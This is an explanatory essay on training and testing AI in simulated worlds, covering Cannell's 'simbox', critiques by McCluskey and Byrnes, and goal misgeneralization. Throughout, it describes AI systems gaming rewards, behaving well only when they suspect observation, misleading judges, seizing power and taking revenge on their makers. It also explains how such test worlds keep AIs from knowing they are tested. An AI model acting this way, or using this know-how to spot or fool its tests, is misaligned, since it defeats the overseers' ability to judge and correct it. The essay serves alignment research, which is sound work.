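# Training AI in simulated worlds, and what such worlds can and cannot show about its behaviour

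## What a simulated training world is and what it is for

A simulated world is a setting that developers build to stand in for reality while they train or test an AI system. It can be a game world, a body of text, or a set of faked tools and people. Companies already train language models in small ones, such as working copies of commercial websites. Some researchers have proposed much larger ones, in which a powerful AI would develop before it had any contact with real people. They hope to improve, or at least measure, the AI's alignment, which is how closely its aims and conduct match what the people it serves or affects would want.

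Suppose that one of the larger worlds is a village. A few hundred people live there among fields, a mill and a market, all of it running inside a data centre. Nobody in the village has a computer or a word for one. One villager is an AI that began with no knowledge, learned to talk from its neighbours, and now trades, keeps its promises and shares its grain in a bad winter. The developers watch for forty simulated years and never see it steal or hurt anyone. (The picture simplifies a 2022 proposal by the AI writer Jacob Cannell, who calls such a sealed-off virtual world a "simbox".)

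It is not obvious what the developers would learn from the forty years. The AI may care about its neighbours. It may instead have worked out that thieves in a small village get caught, or have picked up local customs that give no guidance in a laboratory or on a bank's computer network. These explanations all predict the same conduct inside the village, and their predictions differ only once the AI leaves.

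### How a model learns from its environment

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. An algorithm compares the model's output with the correct output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, developers refine the model for use, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and the algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward may come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic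 check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

A system's training environment is everything it learns from and acts on during training, including texts, tasks, other agents and rewards. The industry uses the term more narrowly. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of the rental site Airbnb, and the instruction is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates. The model reads a structured version of the page, clicks and types, and arrives at an answer. The grader scores the answer, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works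 only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because the algorithm learns by comparing them. Several interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries.

The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the designers intended. Models find and exploit flaws in graders, which is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed ranked resistance to it as their top quality criterion. A simulated village has the same weakness. If the developers score the AI by its neighbours' opinion of it, training will strengthen whatever wins their good opinion, whether or not it helps them.

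### Deployment and distribution shift

Deployment is the use of a system on real tasks, with real people and real consequences, whether inside the company that built it or by customers. The situations that come up in deployment never quite match those in which developers trained or tested the system. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Training in a simulated world can teach an agent the wrong goal. In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level as competently as before. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end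 had always coincided in training, and the agent had learned to do the latter. The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Learning the wrong goal is more worrying because the agent's competence in training looks like success.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states the problem mathematically. There is a true goal (the coin) and a proxy goal (the right-hand end), and a level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there does badly by the true goal. The probability of meeting a distinguishing level is α in training and β in deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, α is zero. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. A system that pursues the proxy then loses almost no reward in training, so training does little to correct it, and it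 does badly by the true goal in nearly every level it meets in deployment.

The problem in CoinRun had a simple fix. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent went on to find coins anywhere. The training world needed enough cases in which the proxy and the goal call for different actions, but it did not need to resemble the test closely. A simulated village can supply some of these cases, such as an unlocked grain store with nobody within a mile, but a village without computers cannot give an AI the choice of whether to copy itself onto another machine. Kindness is also harder to define than getting a coin and has many more proxies, which the designers would have to think of.

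### Why anyone would simulate

Most engineering doesn't need elaborate simulated worlds. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) uses car safety as an example of a field where testing works. Companies crash test cars, drivers try new ones on quiet roads, and a fault that testing misses leads to some accidents and a recall. He doubts that AI safety can work the same way, because the most important behaviour is what a system does once it has the power to overrule the people testing it. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters' love while he still held the throne and learned the truth after he gave it away.

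In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls the underlying difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers must ensure that an AI behaves well in situations where bad behaviour would be catastrophic, but they can train and test it only in situations where bad behaviour would not be. If the AI takes over, they cannot try again. Carlsmith adds that fewer tests are safe as systems improve, since a system that is very good at persuasion or at breaking into computers is dangerous in more situations. Other situations would be safe to test in but are not yet available, such as a world in which cancer has been cured.

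A simulated world can stage such situations. The developers could make the village AI the headman, give it the only key to the granary and command of the militia, and see what happens over the next ten winters. If it starves its rivals, no real person is harmed. Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025) that a main attraction of simulation is that researchers can let events run to an end they could not allow in reality.

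However, the simulation has to be convincing, because a system with aims of its own could behave well when it recognised a test and differently when it did not. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common. Controlling a granary also gives an AI only modest power. An AI that governs a village fairly has shown something about how it treats people who could still, with some effort, remove it.

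### Shaping, testing and keeping in doubt

People propose simulated worlds for three different purposes, but often fail to distinguish them. A simulated world can be used to shape an AI system's values, to test what the system would do, or to leave it unsure whether it is being tested.

When the purpose is to shape values, the village serves as an upbringing, and it succeeds if the AI ends up with better values than it would otherwise have had. In principle, this can work even if the AI knows the village is simulated, as long as what it learns also holds outside the simulation. Children, for example, learn something about fairness from board games while knowing that they are games.

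Developers need to learn something new from a test, so they cannot reuse the situations they trained the AI on. Reusing them is tempting because the same commercial environments serve for both training and benchmarking. An employee of one company that builds these environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber those for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests mislead partly because models have sometimes trained on the test questions. If developers rewarded an AI for sharing grain in a simulated village, its sharing grain in the same village is weak evidence that it is generous. They would need to test it in a different village with different problems, and the AI would have to believe those problems were real.

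Keeping a system in doubt, by contrast, is meant to restrain it even if its values are bad. An AI in the real world, with real power in reach, would still be unable to rule out that its developers were watching from outside and would shut it down for misconduct. In a modest version that Karnofsky describes, training meant to make a system less deceptive may only make it better at judging when deception would be discovered. He thinks this could still be useful if audits were frequent enough in deployment. It does not solve the King Lear problem, however, because audits no longer deter a system that has permanently taken control. More ambitious proposals try to make the system doubt even that it has taken control.

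These purposes can conflict. If the developers find that the village AI shares its grain because it suspects that someone outside its world is watching, the village has failed as an upbringing. It is also spoiled as a test, because the AI's conduct depended on that suspicion. But it is working if the purpose was to keep the AI in doubt.

### Checking a model and checking a training procedure

How much a good result in the village can reassure anyone depends on what the developers then use in the real world. They might release the villager itself, or they might delete it and rerun the training procedure (the code and method that produced it) from scratch in the real world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in a forum comment during an exchange with Cannell in 2022, and took up the argument again in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022).

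If the developers release the trained model, its values have to carry over to people it has never met. An aligned AI in the village wants to help the villagers, but once released it has to want to help humanity. It will also discover that its neighbours were software and that people it never knew planned its childhood. Its goodwill has to survive this discovery, and forty years of good conduct among people it believed were real is weak evidence that it would.

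Running the procedure afresh avoids that difficulty, because the new model is trained on real data and never has to transfer its loyalties from villagers to humans. The approach still depends on the procedure producing aligned models in whatever environment it runs. Byrnes notes that it might do so in every simulated world and still produce misaligned models in reality, because the simulated worlds all differ from reality in the same respects. For example, they have no computers. This helps keep the AI from escaping, since an AI with no concept of a simulation will not look for a way out of one, but it also creates a distribution shift. Byrnes calls the step from agents that have no concept of computation to agents that have one "fraught with danger", and thinks that even testing it in a simulation is risky.

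In a reply that Byrnes prints alongside, Cannell argues that the shift between people born in the year 0 and people born in 2000 has made little difference to human alignment, and that any useful method should be at least as robust as a human brain. The comparison fits only the case where a training procedure is run again, since human biology is something like a procedure that ran again in each century. It doesn't fit the case where an already trained mind is moved to a new world, because nobody has put an adult from the year 0 into 2000 with great power and observed the result. Even for procedures, the comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because many decent people in the year 0 saw nothing wrong with slavery.

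Byrnes thinks that how much a simulated test can show depends largely on why the developers expected the procedure to work. If they have a theory of how it produces good values, they can work out how it might fail and build villages that provoke those failures. If they arrived at it by trial and error, a good result shows only that it worked in the villages they happened to build. He treats the difference as a matter of degree and places Cannell's plan closer to the theoretical end than Cannell does. He also wants work on simulated testing to start now, as extra protection on top of other grounds for confidence.

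Engineers who use reinforcement learning for ordinary purposes face the same choice, with less at stake. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) recalls suggesting a simulator for a project to optimise a wireless network. A collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator was thinking of a "digital twin", accurate enough that a controller trained in it could be used directly in the real network. Jiang wanted a rough simulator for debugging the whole process, after which the team would discard the simulated controller and train another on real data. The rough simulator needs less physical accuracy, but it must reproduce the team's real limits, such as what data it can collect. A method that succeeds in it may still fail in the real system, but testing there helps rule out methods that had no chance of working.

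Applied to the village, that would make a bad result more informative than a good one, because researchers should drop a procedure that keeps producing tyrants there. But Jiang's engineers can also watch their method fail on the real network and then revise it, and Carlsmith's developers cannot count on that chance. They need to learn more from the simulations beforehand, so Kalai proposes running a procedure in many worlds, varied widely enough that the real one could plausibly have been among them. Each world requires another training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers would probably run most of these checks on smaller models, and the increase in size would then be another distribution shift.

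## A virtual society whose members do not know they are AIs

Cannell has proposed a world like the village in two forum posts. In the first, from 2010, its inhabitants were to do research. In the 2022 post they are test subjects, and much of the design is meant to keep them from suspecting that anyone is judging them.

### The 2010 version

*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (Cannell, 2010) proposed that developers raise a community of AIs in a virtual universe where the AIs believed, with good reason, that they were human. The AIs would not try to escape, because nothing in their experience would suggest that there was anywhere to escape to. People who worried about advanced AI at the time mostly pictured a machine that knew what it was and knew about humans. They looked for a way of making decisions that would keep such a machine friendly even after it had rewritten itself.

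The philosopher David Chalmers had already discussed such a virtual world in a talk, which *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports. He came to think that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. Cannell added the idea of an inhabitant that did not want to get out.

Cannell expected AIs modelled loosely on the brain to overtake humans in speed before anything else. He wanted a fast community of them to work on technologies such as uploading, which would copy human minds onto computers and let people think as quickly as the AIs. The operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue. They could also "promote" the most ethical AIs out of the world and eventually tell the others that they were AIs.

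Even then, the inhabitants' religion mattered to Cannell. His default was an atheist world without visible flaws, in which the operators never made direct contact and intervened only through dreams or by briefly taking over a minor character. He noted the irony that atheism, which most of his readers considered the rational view, would be false there. In a theistic world, the operators would play a god, Omega, who worked miracles and could command the inhabitants to get on with their research and avoid dangerous questions, with heaven and hell as incentives. Cannell worried, however, that the inhabitants would become obsessed with Omega. Fantasy and science-fiction worlds would also work, as long as the science the operators wanted fit into them.

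He also suggested falsifying some of the science. If brains seemed more powerful than they are and computers weaker, the inhabitants would take longer to invent AI and start simulating worlds of their own. But researchers misled about computers would be little use for designing better ones. To avoid this, Cannell proposed using one world, with lagging computers, to study brains and another to study computers. A commenter objected more generally that discoveries made under invented physics might not work under ours, so people would have to test everything again at human speed.

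### Who lives in a simbox, and what they may know

Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) avoids that problem because it no longer relies on the inhabitants for inventions. ("LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment".) He now wants to find out which designs for an artificial mind produce agents that use their power to benefit others. Developers score a design in each run, and once a design does well enough, they train it again from scratch in the real world.

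He defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world the way other agents would steer it if they could. He leaves the mathematics informal, but suggests something like a weighted sum of dot products over utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number showing how much an agent wants it. To take the dot product of two agents' utility functions, you multiply their numbers for each outcome and add up the results. Suppose a villager rates a full granary at +5 and a burnt one at −5. An AI that rates them at +1 and −1 gets a total of 10, an indifferent AI gets 0, and an AI that rates them at −1 and +1 gets −10.

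The agents start life knowing nothing, in roughly human bodies, with neural networks that Cannell expects to resemble brains. Their first drive is "empowerment", meaning the pursuit of knowledge and control over their own future. He thinks any mind needs such a drive to learn without constant instruction, but that the drive is plainly unsafe if nothing replaces it. An agent that grows up among others has to predict them, so it learns what they want. The design then connects this learned model of others' wants to the agent's own motivation, and the agent gradually changes from selfish to altruistic.

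The hard part is knowing where to make the connection, because nobody can predict where the model of other people will form in a network of billions of connections. Cannell borrows a solution that he attributes to evolution. A newborn baby has a crude face detector that recognises little more than smileys. It tends to respond at the same moments as the far better face circuits that the brain later learns, which lets the older parts of the brain locate those circuits. Developers would take apart an early agent, extract the circuit that represents what others want, and build it into later agents as a detector of the same kind. Timing also matters, because an agent that changes to altruism too soon may never learn enough about other people to help them, while one that changes too late will already be a powerful, selfish adult. Cannell calls this a design sketch and would test it in the simbox.

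An agent would live among other agents under test and characters run by the world's software. Human players might guide the first generation. Cannell estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at normal speed if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. To make the sharing less obvious, the operators could put 100 copies of one mind into 100 parallel worlds. Each copy would seem to learn almost 100 times faster than it should, but that would be less strange than many copies living in the same world. The first worlds could be simple text adventures, narrated by a language model, in which the agents type what they do and say. Later worlds might look like the building game Minecraft, and the most elaborate like a film.

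The simulated worlds would all be low-technology, historical or invented, and their inhabitants would have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Agents would live and die inside them, and in most cases only their scores would leave the simulation. Cannell argues that this ignorance makes even a powerful design harmless. A genius who grew up in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more probably have become a farmer.

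The developers still need to know whether a design could master technology, and Cannell uses magic to test this. A consistent system of magic is a hard intellectual puzzle, and solving it helps agents survive. It also lets the designers compress centuries of invention into one lifetime and include equivalents of particular technologies, such as a spell that destroys the world for nuclear weapons, or resurrection for uploading.

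### How the judges score altruism

The designers steer agents into situations where the agents' choices matter a good deal to someone else. Random panels of human observers rate what each agent does. The developers combine the ratings, put them on a common scale and train narrow AI systems to predict them, so that far more behaviour can be scored than people could watch. Cannell expects the scores to fluctuate while agents grow up, since even very generous adults may have been selfish children, so he would evaluate each design many times.

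The agents never learn their scores, because information flows only out of a simbox. Reinforcement learning from human ratings can teach a model to please its raters, but these agents have no ratings to learn from. Besides watching what an agent does, the judges can read its past and present thoughts.

This removes one route to deception, but selection can still produce designs that mislead the judges, because the developers see the scores and keep the designs that score well. If the judges share a blind spot, such as a weakness for charm, many rounds of selection will favour charming designs even though no agent has ever tried to charm a judge. Being able to read the agents' thoughts would help the judges only if they could understand them. Peter McCluskey, in *Blog post review* (2022), a response to Cannell, doubts that an agent's inner monologue would translate into English without considerable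 work.

### The winner's choice and the losers' verdict

For the most promising designs, Cannell wants a final test that decides the fate of a whole world. The agents compete and cooperate until one of them acquires overwhelming magical power. That agent can then either give up its own life to bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, or sacrifice everyone else to rule for ever.

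The choice stands in for the one that people fear a real AI might face, between humanity's interests and its own survival. It is also an answer to Karnofsky's King Lear problem, since the developers can watch an agent that believes it has absolute power while they can still shut it down. Conquest alone would not count against the winner. Cannell pointed out in reply to McCluskey that a well-meaning agent might take over a world to stop a worse agent from doing so, and that the real test is what it does next. However, a ruler in the real world would be less likely to face one stark choice than a long series of small temptations, each with a plausible excuse, and a single act of self-sacrifice is weak evidence of how an agent would handle those.

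Cannell adds a second check that does not depend on human judges. The developers run several worlds in parallel, each with its own winner. At the end they copy out the other agents, including the dead ones, let them observe all the worlds from above, and ask each which world it would like to live in. The agents should prefer worlds whose winners treated their subjects well to worlds whose winners tyrannised them.

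He compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from economics that charges each participant for the effect of its presence on everyone else. In an auction of a single painting, the winner pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the painting was worth to the person who would otherwise have bought it. For a simbox, let v_j(with i) be how much agent j values the world that winner i's decision produced, and v_j(without i) how much j would have valued the world that would otherwise have resulted. Winner i's impact is the sum of v_j(with i) − v_j(without i) over all the agents except i, which is large and positive for an altruist.

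The vote is the more original of the two checks, because voters who have lived under a ruler may notice things that an outside panel misses. But it only ranks the winners against one another, so if they are all tyrants, the mildest one comes first. The voters also had the same kind of training as the candidates, and selfish voters might prefer being flattered to living in a fair world.

### Why the world needs a religion

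Cannell worries more that agents in a simbox will come to believe in God than that they will hack their way out, an idea he dismisses as bad science fiction. An agent that believes this life is a test, with a reward or punishment afterwards, has a selfish reason to behave well. Judges who saw it act generously could not tell whether it cared about others or feared hell. They could search its thoughts for the answer, but he thinks that doing so for every important decision might take too many resources.

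In 2010 he had listed heaven and hell among the advantages of a theistic world. His view changed because the world's purpose changed from housing a workforce, which only has to behave well, to running a test, which has to show why its subjects behave well. An agent that believed in divine judgement would be right in a sense, since people outside its world do judge it.

Belief in some sort of afterlife with judgement has appeared repeatedly in human history, while atheism arrived late and may need a good deal of science to support it. Cannell takes some hope from Greek philosophy, which explored a wide range of beliefs, and from Confucianism, which paid little attention to an afterlife. To keep agents from believing in a judgement that rewards kindness, the designers would write the simulated world's religions themselves. These could include an afterlife that simply continues this life, or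 a judgement that has nothing to do with kindness. The Aztecs, for example, believed that a special paradise awaited people who died by lightning or drowning, and an agent with that belief would have no religious motive to share its grain.

McCluskey thinks this worry shows that Cannell expects AIs to resemble humans more than they will. He adds that religions like Christianity and Islam seem to need large populations to develop, probably larger than anyone could afford to simulate. But agents can feel watched without religion. In a village of a few hundred people, gossip has the same effect, whatever the villagers' religion. This is a good reason for Cannell's final test, in which the winner no longer has to care what anyone thinks.

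In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) starts from the finding that models behave better when they believe they are being tested, and proposes a constructed worldview in which an AI believes that someone is always observing it. Habdank wants this belief to restrain an AI in use, but it would ruin Cannell's experiment.

### Realism, size and cost

McCluskey found the simbox promising, and he is fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority. He is less sure they could when containment competes with other aims. A toy world may be rich enough to produce a human-level mind, but researchers would need a more realistic one to judge whether that mind is safe, and the inhabitants learn something about the outside world from every realistic detail.

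Size is one example. McCluskey thinks that a small village would expose many kinds of psychopath, but that a larger society would be needed to show how an AI treats outsiders. An agent in a small world might also have small ambitions, but want much more once it saw how much there was to have. He would therefore make most simulated universes appear vast, with enough resources for enormous computers. If an agent then tried to build a computer the size of a planet, the simulation could not run it, and the agent might realise that its world was simulated. McCluskey guesses that the software would shut down at that point.

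Cannell replied that the simulated physics could rule out computers. Minds there would not be made of matter, and no arrangement of matter could compute anything. He added that space and crowds take little computing power, because video games already generate huge universes full of minor characters, and that most of the computation goes to the intelligent agents. But minor characters do not solve the problem of outsiders. If the next valley contains only simple software, a perceptive agent may learn that strangers really do matter less than neighbours, which is the opposite of the lesson it should take into the real world. One reader of McCluskey's review argued that the test is useful only if all the agent's companions are intelligent and humanlike, and did not expect anyone to have such companions without uploading real people first.

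The two men also disagree about cost. If finding a good design takes N training runs, Cannell thinks doing it safely takes N + 1, with all the experiments in simboxes and one final run in the real world. He estimated that a run would take about 10²⁵ operations, equivalent to a human brain working for 30 years, and cost under $10 million on 2022 hardware.

This calculation assumes that an agent learns mainly by living in a world, as game-playing AIs do. Cannell thought it unlikely that the transformer, the type of network behind language models, would lead to human-level AI in its existing form. Language models have since become far more capable, and they still start by learning from enormous quantities of human writing. A simbox cannot use most of that writing because it would tell the agents about computers, AI and the people who build them. Somebody would have to produce a whole culture's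 books from inside the world, either by simulating the inhabitants for generations or by inventing the books. Cannell answers that the designers only need to filter out modern knowledge, and that language models can help write the histories and systems of magic. McCluskey wonders how much fiction security-minded people would have to write. He thinks the method would fail by default, because the computing would cost so much that the method either could not compete or would lead developers to release an AI after too little testing.

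### Abilities and values that the simbox cannot reach

An AI might also become capable of something only after it leaves. McCluskey considers whether some feature of the simbox might prevent an AI from rapidly improving itself until it leaves, and puts the chance below 1%. That seems low when the designers have deliberately removed programming, the most obvious way for an AI to improve itself.

Magic is supposed to fill such gaps, but this one is hard to fill. Suppose an agent brews a potion that doubles its intelligence. The operators could give it more computing power, but the first human-level AIs will probably need nearly all the power available. They would already be using any better algorithms they knew of. When a critic raised this problem, Cannell replied that brains are close to the limits of efficiency, so an AI that matched them would have little room to improve. If he is wrong,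 he would upgrade agents during the simulation as better methods appeared, and let the safest ones out to help with the research. Another reader, in the comments on *Blog post review*, thought that an AI that programmed better than humans could probably fit much more intelligence into the same hardware. That reader would limit what an AI can do and how fast it learns during testing. This makes the test safer but also less like deployment, where the limits would presumably be looser.

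Values may carry over only in part. Cannell wants agents to learn to help many kinds of being with many kinds of wishes, so that helping humans is one case of a general habit. He also argues that an AI does not need to understand everything that people value, because having more power over their own future helps almost anyone do more of what they want. McCluskey accepts that empowerment might account for more than 95% of human activity but does not think that is enough. He also expects an AI with human-like altruism to share the human wish to be seen as good.

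His example is an AI that offers to upload people by copying them into computers. He would want it to help him if he chose this, but not to press him until he was satisfied that the copy would really be him. An AI that mainly aimed to look helpful might persuade people that the copies were faithful when something essential was missing, and nobody could easily check from outside. Cannell agreed that this was a good test, but conceded that it would be difficult to stage in a world where physics rules out computers. Resurrection by magic is the nearest substitute, but it is a much better test of whether the AI is willing to give people their lives back than of whether it is honest with them about the result.

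### An obedient AI in a world without computers

*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* (2023), another forum post, presents a similar plan with a different goal. Its author came up with the idea independently and adopted the word "simbox" after learning of Cannell's version from a comment. The goal is an AI that carries out orders, accepts corrections and asks permission where appropriate. Human players and software characters give the AI instructions while it grows more powerful than they are. If it kills them, the developers stop the simulation and try another method. The plan's attraction is that developers can retry without limit, and the author notes that SpaceX lost its first three rockets before one succeeded.

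This world contains no computers, programming or science fiction. Humans communicate with the AI only in text, so that it can't overhear the office if someone leaves a microphone on. Paid writers would work with language models to produce the world's library, and three other people would check every text for leaks. The author expects this to cost so much, possibly billions of dollars, that there should be only a few such projects. The intelligence tests include running a chain of bakeries at a profit and inventing the steam engine from a medieval starting point.

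The post also proposes a religion for the society. Its god builds worlds as a hobby, looks in about once every 500 years for inspiration, never interferes and offers no afterlife. The religion's text might take the form of a mountain, so that nobody could suspect a forgery. The author fears that an AI might behave well out of faith, then lose its faith after release and behave badly, as some people do when they stop believing in karma. This adds to Cannell's concern about the judges, because the AI's faith is real and the danger comes from losing it.

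The case for obedience rests on the intuition that doing what someone wants depends little on a world's physics or scenery. The author thinks an AI that obeyed in all of a million varied tests would probably obey outside the simulation too. One commenter objected, much as Byrnes did, that tests without programming reveal little about an AI that later learns to program. The author replied that the simbox would at least eliminate methods that failed even without programming, a more modest claim that is easier to defend. Another difficulty is that an AI trained to obey particular characters in a medieval world would have to decide, after its release, whether the strangers who invented that world have any right to give it orders. Cannell's general altruism partly avoids this question.

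### What the makers owe the inhabitants

When Cannell first described his virtual universe, a reader asked whether he realised he was proposing to put "an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". Cannell called the reply witty and admitted he had not considered the moral implications. By 2022 he had written a section on them. He regards the inhabitants as "mind children" and thinks people should treat them as people would wish to be treated if they lived in a simulation. He qualifies this heavily, because a selfish AI in control of the future would be a disaster, and for now he asks only for concessions that are easy to make.

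Cannell suggests that developers could avoid or fake some of the agents' suffering. Any agent with preferences will dislike some outcomes, but he thinks that human and animal pain goes beyond that. His evidence is suicide, which an agent driven purely by empowerment would never choose, since death is the complete loss of power. The purpose of a simbox limits how much suffering developers can remove. Its agents have to survive in a harsh environment, and a judge can learn little about compassion in a world where nobody is hurt. Characters with no inner life could act out most of the injuries, provided the agents under test could not tell.

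Cannell's other concession is to save every agent of moral worth when developers stop an unproductive world to free computing power, so that someone could revive the agent later. He estimates that a human-like mind could eventually run on 10 watts, which is roughly 100 kilowatt-hours a year, or about $10 of electricity. He also estimates that storing one mind would take ten terabytes, which cost about $100 a year in the cheapest cloud storage in 2022. Storing a mind therefore cost ten times as much per year as running it would eventually cost, though still far less than running it on 2022 hardware. He calculates that the world economy could one day support 100 billion such minds.

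The arithmetic does not determine which stored agents would wake up. Cannell also writes that nobody wants to give resources to completely unaligned beings, so the agents that failed the test might remain in storage indefinitely. They would be there because of a design someone else chose for them and what they did in a world built to tempt them.

It is less clear whether living in a simulation in itself wrongs the inhabitants. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers argues that people in a perfect simulation would have mostly true beliefs and that their lives could be roughly as good as lives outside. On this view, a villager who believes that there is bread on the table is right, and the bread is no less worth having because a computer produces it. But the argument does not excuse the particular falsehoods that a simbox's designers plant, such as an invented history or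 the claim that a god is watching. The designers plant these because the truth would change how the inhabitants behave.

That makes consent nearly impossible, because an agent that had agreed to the test would know about it. The Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* lists participants' consent among the ethical advantages that simulated testing could have over testing in reality, but a simbox lacks this advantage. The closest Cannell's plan comes to asking the agents is the losers' verdict, which they give after they have lived, and in many cases died, in the experiment.

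Some of the AIs would eventually learn that they are AIs. A reader of *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* asked how a compassionate person, raised to value the people of one world, would react to being taken out of it by strangers who had destroyed everyone else like them who failed to please the strangers. The author then added revenge and "mind crime" (the mistreatment of a computer process that has moral value) to the list of ways the plan could fail. To guard against revenge, the author proposed that human-controlled characters lie to AIs, insult them and kill some of them, so that developers could see whether the survivors stayed loyal after becoming stronger than their tormentors. The post compares this to expecting police officers to keep their tempers after someone kills a colleague, but concedes that the officers can hope for justice in court and the AIs cannot.

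The same reader objected to the author's phrase about an AI that "enjoys being our slave", and argued that once AIs were similar enough to human minds, alignment would have to become more cooperative. The author changed the wording and offered another model, in which the AI is like a devoted mother and humanity is like her small children. But the author was reluctant to give up obedience, because any room to disagree would let a much more powerful AI get its way.

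Cannell's plan reduces the danger of revenge by training a new AI in the real world, so that the AI people use has never lived in the village or lost anyone there. But it would still learn about the village from its training data, including how its designers had selected it and what had become of the earlier versions. If the training had worked and the AI cared about all thinking beings, it would have reason to care about those in storage.

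## A replica of the human past

The inhabitants of a simbox need a culture, which its designers could either write themselves or copy from human history, the only process known to have produced human values. In the fullest version of copying, developers would rerun human evolution inside a computer and wait for something like human values to arise again, but nobody can do this. The closest thing that exists is a language model trained only on old books and newspapers, and developers have found it hard to keep modern knowledge out of even these models.

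### Rerunning evolution

The case for rerunning evolution starts from the worry that nobody will work out how to specify human values or train them into a machine. Evolution produced creatures with human values without anyone understanding those values. If a similar process would reliably produce similar values, developers could simulate it and let the resulting minds grow into a superintelligence. This superintelligence would be more a successor species than an assistant, since it would care about roughly what people care about but nobody would have designed it to serve them.

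With unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the past, developers could simulate humanity itself. The simulated people could then improve their own minds, or spend thousands of subjective years working on the alignment problem. If developers' knowledge were incomplete, they could instead evolve some other intelligent species and hope that its values resembled ours. Since developers have neither unlimited computing power nor complete knowledge, the practical version of the plan keeps only the features of human evolution that matter for values. Perhaps it matters that genes fix the basic layout of the brain, that people can find out what others think by questioning them, or that humans form couples and fall in love. Developers would include as many of these features as they could. They might also breed the last few generations selectively for caution and willingness to cooperate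 with strangers, much as people turned wolves into dogs.

The plan depends on how sensitive human values are to the way they arose. A familiar argument in AI safety is that values are fragile. An AI with all our values except the love of novelty, for example, might fill the future with one ideal experience replayed for ever. A supporter of the plan can accept that omitting one value could matter this much, and still think that a slightly different evolutionary history might have led to nearly the same values. One proponent thought it quite possible that replicating fewer than 100 features of human evolution would be enough to secure half the value of a future that humans would choose on reflection, but gave the whole plan less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. The plan would fail if our values depend on a long series of accidents, because nobody could identify them all.

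The historical record cannot settle this, because human evolution happened only once. To learn whether love matters, someone would have to rerun the process without it and compare the results, which nobody can do. Other species provide a little evidence. Elephants evolved separately from us and also look after their young and their companions, which suggests that some of what we value arises easily, but nobody has seen what elephants would do with great power.

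Cannell estimates that one humanlike upbringing would take about 10²⁵ operations and cost under $10 million. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so simulating an upbringing for each would take about 10³⁶ operations and, at his prices, cost up to 10¹⁸ dollars, or about 10,000 times the world's annual economic output. That leaves out the much longer period before there were humans, as well as the climates, diseases and animals that shaped them. Evolution is wasteful, and a designed version might be thousands of times cheaper, but a thousandfold saving would still leave a cost of ten years' world output. Competition makes the expense a bigger problem. The leading developers might agree to follow the plan if it cost three times as much as training an ordinary AI, but at 1,000 times the cost, anyone who ignored the agreement would finish far ahead.

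Nobody knows what early humans said to one another, how they punished cheats, or how often a band took in a stranger. These are the details most likely to matter for values, and cheaper computers would not supply them.

### Growing up in an earlier century

Cannell's own suggestion is much more modest. In a discussion of his simbox proposal, he described an unconstrained training run in which an agent spends perhaps five years learning to see and move, then learns language and goes on the internet. He wrote that a constrained run would be the same, except that the agent would grow up in a much earlier period. He expected the historical setting to cost little compared with the AI. He also thought an agent would need about 20 years of experience, which copies running in parallel could gather in about ten weeks.

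A simulated replica of the human past reproduces the surroundings people lived in but leaves out the process that made them what they are. The agent's drives come from its designers, so its good behaviour would be evidence about their design, not about whether history tends to produce good values.

The agent would also need something to read. A replica of a real century can use the books people wrote at the time, so nobody has to write new ones, as they would for an invented world.

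### Models trained only on old text

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data is meant to end. Commercial models have recent cutoffs, but since 2025 several teams have trained "vintage" models with cutoffs a century or more ago.

It would be much easier to tell an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested how well this works. They collected 900 historical events that the language model Llama 3.3 could date correctly. They then told the model its knowledge stopped in the year of the event, or up to nine years earlier, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Under that cutoff, the correct answer was no. With a plain instruction, Llama gave that answer 72% of the time on average, and about 90% of the time when it first had to restate its cutoff and recall a relevant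 fact with its date.
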